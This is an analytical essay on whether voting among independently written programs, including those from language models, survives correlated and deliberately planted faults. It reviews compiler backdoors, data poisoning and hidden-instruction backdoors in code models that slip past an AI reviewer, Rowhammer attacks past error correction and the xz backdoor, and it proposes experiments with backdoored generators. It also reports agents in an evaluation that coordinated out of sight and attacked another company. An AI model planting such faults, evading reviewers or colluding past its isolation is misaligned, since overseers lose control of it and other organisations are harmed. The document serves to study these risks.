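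Ron and colleagues do not report how often the average pair of programs failed together, or that 18 failed at once, but their published totals fit only a very simple pattern. Eighteen programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and two others failed together on ten other inputs. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, apparently never together with any other. These failures match the voting results. Of the 17,296 ways to pick three of the 48 programs, 5,406 include at least two of the 18 and 46 include the other pair. These 5,452 triples have failures, which leaves 11,844 without any, exactly the number Ron and colleagues report. The pattern also gives their average of 130.99 failures per triple.

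The pattern explains why the worst triple failed on 419 inputs. Any triple with two of the 18 programs is wrong on all of those inputs, and no triple can contain both two of the 18 and the pair that shares the other ten.

The 18 programs come from different agents and all three languages. Ron and colleagues trace the dominant failures to the circumcircle mistake, which affects two of the fifteen conditions in the specification. One typical Pascal version first checks that no two of the three points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle. It then computes the circle through all three points and checks that this is small enough. The first check is correct, but the second wrongly rejects some obtuse triangles. The formula for a circle through three points is standard geometry, so it is an understandable choice for many authors, human or not.

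Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But about 218 of the 387 failures come from the worst program, whose 10,469 failures are averaged over 48 programs, and two other programs always outvote it. The 419 shared inputs contribute about 157, which voting only reduces to 131. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures that were peculiar to one program, but only about a sixth of the shared ones. A vote among five would reduce the average only to about 111.

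The worst program also makes the failures look less correlated than they are. If failures were independent, about 115 inputs would be expected to cause joint failures. About 85 of those would have involved the worst program, but none of these seem to have occurred. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 31, while the observed number is still 429.

A team could have done as well without voting if it had known to use OpenAI's Codex, since all 11 admitted Codex programs ran on the million inputs without a failure. But the team would learn this only after testing against a reference program, and the result might not hold for another task.

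Both experiments used the same specification, which limits how far their results apply to software in general. The specification has also been public for forty years, so the models' training data may include solutions to it. Ron and colleagues ran each configuration once, and a second run could give somewhat different counts.

The test inputs matter at least as much. Ron and colleagues drew them uniformly from the input domain, while the 1986 inputs followed what engineers at Boeing considered a realistic pattern of use. The figure of 419 in a million is how often uniform inputs produce the kind of triangle that causes failures. An object flying straight past a radar would leave echoes almost in a line, and three such points form a very flat triangle with an enormous circumcircle. The same 18 programs might fail far more often on such inputs.

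### Contest problems and twelve models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems to avoid depending on one specification. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts for each combination, for a total of 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

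They then measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting these programs achieved. In their analysis a program, or a vote, counts as correct on a problem only if it passes every test. They define the *redundancy effectiveness* of voting as

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members),

with the numerator and the denominator each summed over many groups of programs. A value of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would if failures were independent, and 0 means that it didn't help at all.

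For example, suppose three programs each fail two of 20 tests. None of them is correct, so their average reliability is zero. If each program's failures fell on random tests, two or more programs would fail a given test with probability 0.028, and the vote would pass all 20 tests with probability 0.972²⁰, or about 57%. If the vote passes all 20 tests for only 20% of many such triples, the effectiveness is 0.20/0.57, or about 0.35.

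The measured effectiveness was 0.43 for votes among three programs and 0.44 for votes among five. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, it fell to 0.27 and 0.24, respectively. Varying the programming language or prompt made much less difference than varying the model. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts, which show that only about 68% of the programs left after filtering passed every test. Perhaps the 0.88 excludes the edge cases.

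The average of 0.43 includes triples in which two of the three programs are fully correct. In these triples the vote succeeds wherever the third program's faults lie, so the definition gives them an effectiveness of 1. The average for triples in which failures could coincide must therefore be lower than 0.43.

No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, while the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs did worse than the average single program, which can happen when most of the programs get the same hard inputs wrong.

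Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On some problems, programs that failed in different ways often did so for the same reason. In one problem about the layout of a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had made the same mistake of looking at totals, such as the grid's size, instead of where the values were. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, which is a problem for any system with hostile users because boundary values are among the first things an attacker tries.

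The study leaves out the largest models. Its measure treats all ordinary tests as equally difficult, and all edge cases as equally difficult, so some of the correlation simply reflects hard tests. That correlation still harms a voting system. Contest problems also have clear specifications with one right answer. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence, which seems plausible, since an unclear specification could lead to the same mistake in several versions.

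### Rewriting a program that already exists

It takes less work to get several versions by having language models rewrite an existing program. Rewriting can preserve the program's behaviour more reliably than writing a new one from a specification, but it may also preserve the program's faults.

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) guards against compiler bugs by rewriting functions. A compiler sometimes translates a correct program into wrong machine code without warning. In one reported case, a short C program that should print −3 prints −1 after the Clang compiler optimises it. Such bugs often depend on small details of the source code, so a differently written function with the same meaning may not trigger them. The tool uses a language model to write variants of a C function, in C or in Go, and builds them into one program that stops if their outputs differ.

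A variant must compile on its own and within the larger project, and pass the project's tests. A formal equivalence checker must then prove that it behaves like the original function. For 30 functions from cryptography and multimedia projects, 234 variants passed these checks, and 126 of them still differed from one another after compilation and optimisation.

The equivalence proof is a strong check on the language model. If the checker is sound, it will reject any variant with a hidden trigger, because the variant would differ from the original on the triggering input. But the proof does not protect against the author of the original. If the original function computes the circumcircle, every accepted variant gives the same wrong answers, and a variant that computed the correct circle would fail the check. The design also does not protect against a tampered compiler, which could corrupt every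 variant and the code that compares them.

Proofs about Byzantine faults in replicated systems assume a limit on how many replicas are faulty, but in practice all the replicas often run the same code, so one bug can affect them all. *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) used four language models to rewrite individual functions in three replicated systems whose machines must reach agreement, producing 4,945 patches. In the most successful case, the patches could replace up to 65% of the code.

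Their functions deal with stored state and network messages, which makes equivalence much harder to prove, so the researchers rely on tests. A patch must compile and pass the existing tests. One replica with the patch must then work alongside three unmodified ones, even after the researchers crash the leading replica. Later, four heavily rewritten replicas must run together in a longer stress test. To catch cosmetic changes, one tool checks for copied source code and another compares the machine code. About 6.5% of the patches from openly available models passed every check, compared with 19.4% from a commercial model.

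These checks show that the new code works in the tested situations and looks different from the old code. They don't measure whether two replicas fail on the same input, and Vogel and colleagues say that they cannot show fault independence. The Pascal, Python and Rust programs that share the circumcircle mistake would also differ by both tools' measures.

Rewriting can remove faults, though. The researchers had models rewrite three functions with known security bugs, without mentioning the bugs, and the models fixed all three. Two of the bugs were public and may have been in the training data, but the third, which let one replica impersonate another, was unpublished. Three examples are too few to estimate a success rate. Models can also introduce faults. One rewritten function, meant to recognise duplicate requests, dropped a check on their sequence numbers, and the system misbehaved when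 it ran.

Vogel and colleagues estimate the risk from remaining bugs by assuming that an attacker exploits any given bug with a fixed probability. They take values of 1.3% and 3.7% from earlier research on vulnerabilities. These values may be sensible for accidental bugs, which an attacker still has to find. Someone who planted a bug already knows where it is and how to use it, so the probability is then close to 100%.

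### Compilers that fail differently

Some existing programs do seem to fail separately. A research group spent about three years looking for bugs in C compilers, many of which were written independently. The group generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the compiled programs' output. It reported some 300 bugs but never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result.

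One likely reason is that most of these bugs were deep in the optimisers, which rewrite a program in a compiler's own internal format to make it faster. Each compiler has its own format and optimisations, so its developers solve problems that the others' developers never meet. The student programs and the agents' programs had to solve the same geometry problems directly from the specification, and they went wrong in the same places. Diversity may therefore work better for large programs with complex internals than for small functions that follow a specification closely.

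This evidence is weaker than a count of coincident failures. Comparing compilers reveals a bug only when their results differ, so the group would have missed any mistake that all the compilers shared. The random programs also left out some obscure parts of the language, where compiler writers may well misread the standard in the same way. Finally, the group looked for identical wrong results, but two compilers can also fail on the same program with different results. A vote among three would then have no majority, although the voter could still raise an alarm.

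### An average over versions and inputs

Experiments like these estimate how much voting helps on average when the versions come from a particular group of authors, the inputs come from a particular distribution, and nobody chooses the faults. A team that expects only accidental faults can learn from them that a second model helps more than a second programming language, and that voting will probably help, but much less than 3*p*² suggests.

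An opponent who controls the inputs can make some triples fail every time without planting a fault. In the experiment with coding agents, the average triple failed on 131 inputs in a million. But 5,406 of the 17,296 triples, or 31%, contain at least two programs that fail on the same 419 inputs. A person who knows about the circumcircle mistake can send only those inputs, and any such triple will then return at least one wrong value each time.

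The counts are even less informative if the opponent also writes the programs. If two otherwise correct versions in a triple had shared a 64-bit trigger, Ron and colleagues would almost certainly have counted that triple among the 11,844 that never failed.

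## Experiments with deliberately faulty code generators

The students and coding agents in those experiments were trying to write correct programs. Other researchers have deliberately built code generators, first compilers and later language models, that produce faulty programs. A defender can check a compiler for hidden behaviour by comparing two files, as long as a second compiler doesn't hide the same behaviour. That check doesn't work for language models, for reasons that also affect how reliable a vote among their programs is.

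### A compiler with clean source code

People who review a program usually read its source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that the two can differ even when no source code shows the difference. Thompson changed the Unix C compiler in two ways. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. When it compiled its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler.

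Thompson could then restore the compiler's original source code, and anyone who read it would see nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from that source would not remove the changes, because the compiler is written in C and needs an existing C compiler to build it. The altered compiler copies its changes into the new one.

Thompson had read of the possibility in an Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed, and that the compiler never left the company. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool that would have shown the group the machine code in readable form.

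If a compiler like this builds all the versions in a vote, it can add the same password to each, even if three teams each wrote a correct login program.

### Compiling twice

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops and tests a way to detect such a compiler, based on an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The defender needs the suspect compiler's executable, the source code it supposedly came from, and a second compiler for the same language.

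Suppose the suspect's makers built it by having it compile its own source code, as is common. The defender first compiles that source code with the second compiler, which produces a new compiler called stage 1. Its machine code looks quite different from the suspect's because the two compilers that produced them generate code differently. The defender then compiles the same source code with stage 1 to produce stage 2, and compares stage 2 with the suspect bit for bit.

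If the suspect compiler has no hidden code, it should match stage 2 exactly. Two C compilers produce different machine code for a short program that prints 2 + 2, but both compiled programs print 4. Similarly, stage 1 and a suspect without hidden code are the same program compiled differently, so they give the same output for the same input. Given the suspect's source code, the suspect outputs a copy of itself and stage 1 outputs stage 2, so the two files are identical. If the suspect contains code that is not in its source, stage 2 lacks that code and the files differ.

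If a different compiler built the suspect, the defender starts with that parent compiler's source code instead. The second compiler compiles the parent's source, and the resulting binary compiles the suspect's source.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that if stage 2 and the suspect are identical, the suspect does exactly what its source code specifies. The proof assumes that the second compiler translates the source correctly and that the source describes a compiler that can compile itself correctly. The defender must also trust the computers that run the two steps, the tool that compares the files, and the process that supplied them.

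Wheeler also proved that an uncorrupted suspect compiler always matches if its makers built it as they claim and it is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). A mismatch therefore proves that some assumption is false, but the cause may not be an attack.

Neither theorem shows that the source code is harmless. If an attacker has written a secret password into the source, the files still match, and a person has to find the password by reading it.

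### Four compilers

| Suspect compiler | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny C Compiler 0.9.22 | GCC | identical, after two changes to the suspect's source |
| Honest Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | identical |
| Malicious Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | different |
| C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's C++ compiler | identical, after a change to the build procedure |

The malicious Lisp compiler came from earlier research by Goerigk. It compiled a factorial program correctly and could reproduce itself exactly, so it passed the usual compiler self-test. But it replaced a login program with a different one. The differences Wheeler listed between this compiler and stage 2 included code that compared the input with the login program, a check that has no legitimate purpose in a compiler.

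Two compilers with no planted faults also failed to match at first. The Tiny C Compiler had a known defect that made it use longer forms of some instructions than necessary. It also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and left arbitrary values in the other two. GCC's build procedure copied one library from the first stage instead of rebuilding it, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. Wheeler took a long time to trace these causes, and a team that gets a mismatch can expect the same.

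The makers of Fedora, a version of Linux, had not recorded enough information to reproduce the GCC file they distributed, so Wheeler built a fresh copy of GCC and tested that instead. The tests show that the method works on a full-sized compiler and exposes one small malicious compiler. None of the tests used a compiler that an attacker had altered without the tester's knowledge.

### Bugs and shared attacks

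The second compiler only has to translate one program correctly. It can contain bugs, or even malicious code, that affect other programs. A bug that affects this one will probably change stage 2 and cause a false alarm. To hide an attack, a bug would have to accidentally reproduce the suspect compiler's hidden code in stage 2, bit for bit.

An attacker can arrange this match by putting the same secret code into both compilers. The second compiler then inserts the code into stage 1, and stage 1 inserts it into stage 2. The files are therefore identical, and the comparison cannot reveal this deliberate common-mode failure.

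Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs share mistakes, and Wheeler considers whether this undermines the method. Two compilers could mistranslate the same line of source in the same way, and the check would then pass even though the suspect compiler does not exactly match its source. Wheeler accepts this because the check is meant to find hidden code that copies itself, which two people would not both write by mistake.

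Double-compiling also has to work on only one input, the compiler's source code, which the defender already has, whereas a vote has to be right on every input that arrives in use, including those an opponent picks later. Comparing compilers on many random programs would be a much weaker check. That method found some 300 accidental bugs in the research described earlier, but Wheeler considers it "extremely unlikely" to expose a compiler like Thompson's, which misbehaves on only two programs.

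The defender can choose the second compiler after the suspect compiler is final. The attacker would then have to put matching secret code in every compiler the defender might choose. A defender can make this harder by using a compiler older than the suspect, since its developers are unlikely to have planned for a program that did not exist yet. This requires an old copy that nobody has tampered with. A defender can also write a slow, simple compiler and keep it private.

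### What a language model lacks

Double-compiling depends on a compiler giving the same output each time and on its source code determining what that output should be. A language model usually meets neither condition.

A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so two runs on the same request usually produce different programs. A team can remove this variation by fixing the random numbers and the order of arithmetic. But as in refereed computation, matching outputs would then show only that both computers ran the same model, including any backdoor in it.

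The other difference is harder to remove. A request such as "write the circle test" does not determine the text of the program, so two honest models will write different programs, and a mismatch between them is not evidence of a fault. The closest thing to a model's source code is its training data and the program that trained it. In principle, someone could repeat the training exactly and compare the resulting models bit for bit. But a match would not rule out poison in the training data, which for a large model is too long for a person to read.

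That leaves comparing behaviour. Wheeler avoided this for compilers because no general procedure can decide whether two different programs always behave alike. Someone testing a code generator would have to compare the programs it writes for every possible request, and then each program's output for every possible input, since a trigger may be in the request or the input. As with random tests of a single program, clean results on ordinary requests are almost no evidence of how the generator handles a request containing a trigger the tester did not think of.

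Double-compiling remains useful for software that language models write, because it can check the compiler that turns their source code into machine code. The team then no longer has to assume that nobody has tampered with this compiler, and has only the versions themselves left to check.

### Three ways to plant a backdoor

*Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of attack on code models. In *data poisoning*, the attacker controls only some training examples, for example by publishing them on GitHub and waiting for developers to collect them. In *model poisoning*, the attacker controls the training itself. The difference matters for voting because someone inside one vendor can poison that vendor's model, whereas poisoned examples on a public site may end up in the models of several vendors.

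According to *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), an early attack on two code-suggestion systems used training examples that contained the insecure code itself. A tool that scans source code for security mistakes could have found and removed those examples before training, although such a filter helps only against mistakes it recognises.

An attacker can also hide instructions in the text that a model reads before the user's request, without changing the model's training. Some companies let outside developers publish customised assistants whose instructions users cannot see. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The models worked normally until a trigger appeared, and then the attack succeeded in up to 88.7% of code generation cases.

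Chen and colleagues also measured how well GPT-5.4, used as an automated reviewer, could recognise malicious instructions. When tested on three older attacks, it caught every example of one, missed 20% for each of the other two, and raised no false alarms on clean instructions. It missed up to 100% of the examples of their own attack, which they had refined with detection in mind. A team relying on the results for the older attacks would have expected it to catch at least 80%.

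Hidden instructions are a danger for voting because several models can receive the same ones. If someone tampers with the project instructions that a team sends to models from three vendors, all three models receive the same trigger.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker can poison a model by planting documents in public data. Researchers used to state the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models would be hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

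Poisoning the training data with 100 documents did not work, but 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

In a random audit like the one described earlier, an auditor must read about 1.2% of the training documents to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents, however large the training set is. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is about 3 billion tokens, and the auditor must recognise the poisoned document on sight. A larger training set means more reading for the auditor, but the attacker still needs only the same number of poisoned documents.

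Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The models still refused when the trigger was absent, and usually when a similar phrase replaced it, so a tester who guessed almost the right trigger would probably see normal behaviour.

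Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that triggered gibberish, a switch from English to German, or compliance with harmful requests, but none that triggered faulty code. They leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents. Faulty code that compiles, passes tests and fails only on chosen inputs is much more complicated than gibberish, so 250 documents may be too few for a code backdoor.

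### Further training and scanning

A vendor may not be able to remove a backdoor through later training. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors that researchers had trained into language models could persist through safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of that work, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, although they had not been introduced during the initial training on general text.

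Souly and colleagues continued training a model with the language-switching backdoor on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had only three cases and drew no general rule from them. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they consider earlier findings on this inconclusive.

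Another option is to scan a finished model for data poisoning. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) compares scanners on 7-billion-parameter code models from three families. A scanner called BAIT flagged every clean model as well as the altered ones. A modified version of BAIT flagged no clean models but found only 30% of the altered ones. The best method found all the altered models and flagged no clean ones.

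That is a good result, but it covers only backdoors from a known collection, and the proofs about undetectable backdoors rule out a scanner that always works. Research on attacks also continues. *AKRASIA* (2026), for example, studies hidden backdoors in code models that reason before they answer.

### Planted and unprompted misbehaviour

In all of these studies, researchers chose the trigger and the bad behaviour, so the success rates are not estimates of how often a model would sabotage code because of its own aims.

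Unprompted sabotage would also need a different kind of experiment. When researchers plant a backdoor, they know the trigger and can count how often it works. If a model had developed such behaviour by itself, nobody would know the trigger, and each fault might be an ordinary mistake. Researchers could instead give the model pairs of equally difficult tasks, where a scheming model would gain from a fault in only one. If faults were much more common in the tasks where it would gain, chance and difficulty would not explain the difference. The experiment would still test only for motives the researchers had thought of.

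### The missing vote

None of these studies takes a vote among programs from a backdoored generator, or among programs from several models that share a poisoned source, though someone may have done so elsewhere. The closest of them may be *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a defence against backdoors in models that write Verilog, a language for describing chips. It acts while the model generates code, which suits hardware because a fault in a finished chip is hard to repair.

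Researchers have studied voting as a defence against poisoned data in classifiers, models that only choose a label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method that divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes the majority label, so a poisoned example can influence only one vote. The method assumes that only a small share of the dataset is poisoned. *SafeNet* (2022) applies a similar idea to organisations that train models together, and in some cases it tolerates poison in about 30% of the training data. It works even if nobody can detect a backdoor, as long as the attacker reaches only a minority of the models.

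Separate training data might protect code generators less well. Suppose three vendors each trained on a different third of the public web, and 250 documents were enough to poison any model. An attacker whose documents were spread evenly would need about 750 to poison all three, which is still a small number. In reality, vendors probably collect much of the same public text, in which case the same 250 documents could reach all of them.

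A direct experiment could reuse the Launch Interceptor Program, which already has a reference program and results from students and agents for comparison. The planted faults could be harmless errors in geometry. The experiment would need at least four groups of authors.

| Authors of the three versions | What the experiment would measure |
|---|---|
| Three clean models from different vendors | how often accidental faults coincide |
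| One backdoored model and two clean ones | whether the attacker can exploit the clean models' own mistakes |
| Three runs of one backdoored model | whether separate runs write matching faults |
| Three vendors' models trained on the same poisoned documents | whether a shared source affects all three, and how strongly |

A rough prediction for the third group assumes that, once the trigger is present, each run independently writes the same planted fault with probability 0.887, the highest rate that Chen and colleagues report for code generation. At least two of three versions then contain the fault with probability 3 × 0.887² − 2 × 0.887³, or about 96%, so voting would make the attack more reliable than it is against a single program. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this whenever more than half the versions fail on the same input. If each run wrote the fault only 30% of the time, voting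 would reduce the attacker's success rate to about 22%.

The prediction assumes that all the planted faults match, which may be wrong if the generator decides where to put them. To test this, researchers could train a model to spoil one of the fifteen geometric conditions without telling it which one, and collect 200 separate pairs of programs. If the model chose at random, about 13 pairs would have the same condition spoiled. If 30 or more did, separate copies of the model would be converging on the same condition without communicating.

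The researchers would have to run every triple on two sets of inputs, the million ordinary ones and the inputs that activate the planted faults. Averaging the results over both sets would hide the attack because the second set is so small. For each input, they would record whether the vote produced a correct answer, no majority, or a wrong answer without an alarm. They would also record how many faulty programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, since a program that fails them is excluded from the vote.

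Two separate teams should run the experiment, one training a model to plant faults and the other writing the tests and the voter. In the first round, neither team would know the other's choices. In the second, the attacking team would see the tests and the voter before training its model. If voting worked much less well in the second round, its protection would depend on keeping the defence secret, which is difficult when a coding agent can read the project's files.

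## Deployed systems whose redundancy was designed for chance

Some systems in everyday use rely on redundancy designed for accidental faults, and both researchers and attackers have found ways around it.

### Memory that corrects one flipped bit

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and cosmic rays or electrical interference occasionally flip a bit. Servers therefore use *error-correcting memory*, which typically stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. The usual code has a minimum distance of 4, so it corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. Three flipped bits may leave the word one bit away from a wrong codeword. The memory controller then flips that fourth bit and delivers wrong data without an alarm.

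Natural faults rarely exceed what this code can correct. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, give fault rates for server memory from two manufacturers. At those rates, a module with 18 chips would develop a fault that this code can't correct about once every 280 to 370 years. About 23% of the faults affect several bits, for example along a row or column, so bit errors are not all independent. *Cerberus* (2026) describes such clustered errors as increasingly common in modern memory. But manufacturers can measure these patterns and choose a code to suit them. In Beigi and colleagues' analysis, Chipkill, a stronger code that can repair the failure of a whole chip, corrects every single-chip fault.

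In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program deliberately flips bits by accessing certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, which may belong to another user. Many security researchers expected error correction to limit the attack to crashing computers, because an attacker seemed very unlikely to flip exactly the right combination of bits. *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, 2019) showed on one AMD and three Intel systems that error correction made reliable attacks harder but still possible. The same weak bits flip each time, so an attacker can locate them one by one while the memory corrects each flip, and later flip several in one word together. Loeb reports in *Rowhammer Vulnerability Can Bypass ECC Memory Chips* that the attack could take from 32 minutes to a week. The researchers did not advise anyone to stop using error correction, since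 it still corrects random errors.

Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, extended this to a newer generation of servers. They tested 30 modules that Hynix made between 2017 and 2022. With error correction off, they flipped bits in all 30 on special test hardware and in 24 on an Intel server. With the server's default settings, which include error correction, they took about two and a half hours to get flipped bits past the protection without crashing the server. The server then accepted digital signatures that the original key had not produced.

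Intel's code on these servers can repair a whole failed chip, yet two flipped bits were often enough to cause a wrong correction. This can happen when two codewords differ in four bits and two of those bits lie in the same chip. If an attacker flips the other two, the word differs from the wrong codeword only in that chip, so the controller "repairs" the chip and produces the wrong codeword. Chip repair, the feature that helps most with accidental faults, can therefore reduce the number of bits an attacker has to flip.

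### More flips instead of better-placed ones

Graphics processors (GPUs) have the same weakness. In 2025, after the first Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, Nvidia told owners to switch on error correction, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. This stopped every attack known at the time. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how few bits those attacks flipped. The best of them flipped 758 bits per gigabyte on Nvidia's A6000 card, whereas the GPUThor attack flipped about 114,000.

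If flips fall at random, the number of words with two flips grows with the square of the number of flips. For 16-byte words, 758 flips per gigabyte should produce about 0.004 such words per gigabyte, and 114,000 flips should produce nearly 100. The same calculation applies to the four cards that Lin and colleagues tested with error correction off.

| Card | Flips in the tested memory | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found |
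|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | about 18,200 | 10 | 13 |
| A4500 | about 18,800 | 10 | 15 |
| A5000 | about 94,400 | 266 | 306 |
| A6000 | about 57,200 | 49 | 53 |

The bit flips were distributed among the words almost as independent faults would be, but assuming a low fault rate would have been badly wrong. The attacker can also return to words that happen to contain more than one weak bit. This is close to Pippenger and McCann's circuit model, in which faults occur at random places but their effects are chosen.

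With error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the card detected but could not correct, or about one an hour. They also caused one triple flip that the card corrected wrongly. For comparison, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted 32 double-bit errors on 848 Nvidia cards over 855 days, or about one per 540,000 card-hours. The two rates come from different models of card, some of which use another type of memory. Only six of the 848 cards had double-bit errors, mostly during initial testing, so the natural rate for a healthy card is probably lower.

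Detecting an error did not always prevent harm. The A6000 kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after it detected an uncorrectable error. On some host computers, this was long enough for an attacker's program to use the corrupted data and gain full control of the machine. The delivery van's switch had the same weakness when it checked too late. The attack flipped no bits on the newer cards and other memory types that Lin and colleagues tried.

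Nvidia responded with a new security notice in August 2026, while Intel and the motherboard maker ASRock told Kamadan and colleagues that their attack was out of scope. Researchers at ETH Zürich and Google broke the protections of newer DDR5 memory in 2025. They recommended refreshing the memory three times as often, which stopped the bit flips on their test systems (The Hacker News, *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds*, 2025). They also warned that nobody can update the memory chips already in use.

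Lin and colleagues suggest stronger codes and memory that counts how often programs activate each row, then refreshes neighbouring rows in time to prevent errors. Counting seems more promising because it limits how many faults an attacker can cause, leaving the code to handle the random faults it was designed for. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, since *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) notes that even preparing an attack causes detectable errors. However, on the cards Lin and colleagues tested, the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

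### Many distributors, one release

People and organisations can also provide redundancy. xz Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that many Linux systems include. Anyone could read its source code, and distributors such as Debian, Fedora and Arch each prepared their own packages, so it seemed that a malicious change would have to get past many potential reviewers and several separate organisations.

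Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that could compromise SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers. Linux Compatible lists security notices about the same release from Debian, Gentoo, Arch, Kali and Fedora. The distributors built their packages separately but from one project's published source code, so a vote among the packages would have accepted the backdoor unanimously.

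Public access to the code didn't help much either. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in compressed files disguised as test data, so the public repository looked normal. Another part existed only in the release archives that distributors download. As with Thompson's compiler, the code people could read differed from the code computers ran. Comparing an archive with the repository would have revealed the extra part, but archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would not have seemed alarming.

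Andres Freund found the xz backdoor by accident. His *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) says that he had noticed SSH logins using too much processor time, along with errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself. Freund worked on the PostgreSQL database and, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, said he was not a security analyst.

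The discovery may not have depended on luck alone, because the slow logins were repeatable and someone else might have investigated them later. If 1,000 people had noticed them and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of tracing the cause, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. With 10,000 people, success would be almost certain. But if the attacker had written a faster backdoor that caused no memory errors, nobody would have had these reasons to investigate, however many people used the software.

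Slow updates probably also helped. Most of the affected distributions were very new or updated continuously, while others had not yet adopted the release. Waiting gives people time to find accidental bugs, and it also protected users from this deliberate fault because Freund found it within about five weeks. Waiting would not have helped against a backdoor that stayed hidden for years.

The immediate remedy was to return to a version before 5.6.0. Anthony Liguori (2024), replying on the same mailing list, advised against trusting even older archives from the project's site, because the attacker evidently had the key used to sign them. Freund thought the developer who made the changes was probably involved, though a compromised computer could also have explained them. Ivan Delalande (2024), in another reply, hoped that recent Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny.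 If one malicious person contributed to both xz and the kernel, it would have been a mistake to count them as independently written parts.

### Separate agents that shared a message board

A team that runs several copies of an AI agent may assume that the copies act independently because each has its own isolated environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigation was short, with six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing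 important to their conclusions.

The agents attacked another organisation's systems while trying to do well in a test. They did not hide a fault in a program someone had asked them to write.

Several of the earlier guarantees, including self-correction with four copies of a program, require copies that cannot communicate. In this incident, running the agents in separate environments was not enough to justify counting them as 1,200 independent parts.

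These numbers should not be used to estimate a correlation for generated code. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, so even agents that could communicate did not all act alike. Because the agents did communicate, the incident is also no evidence about whether isolated copies would choose matching faults.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay in their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. A program that only multiplies numbers and has no network access should be much easier to isolate than an agent that needs tools to do its work.

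### A planted change that a routine check caught

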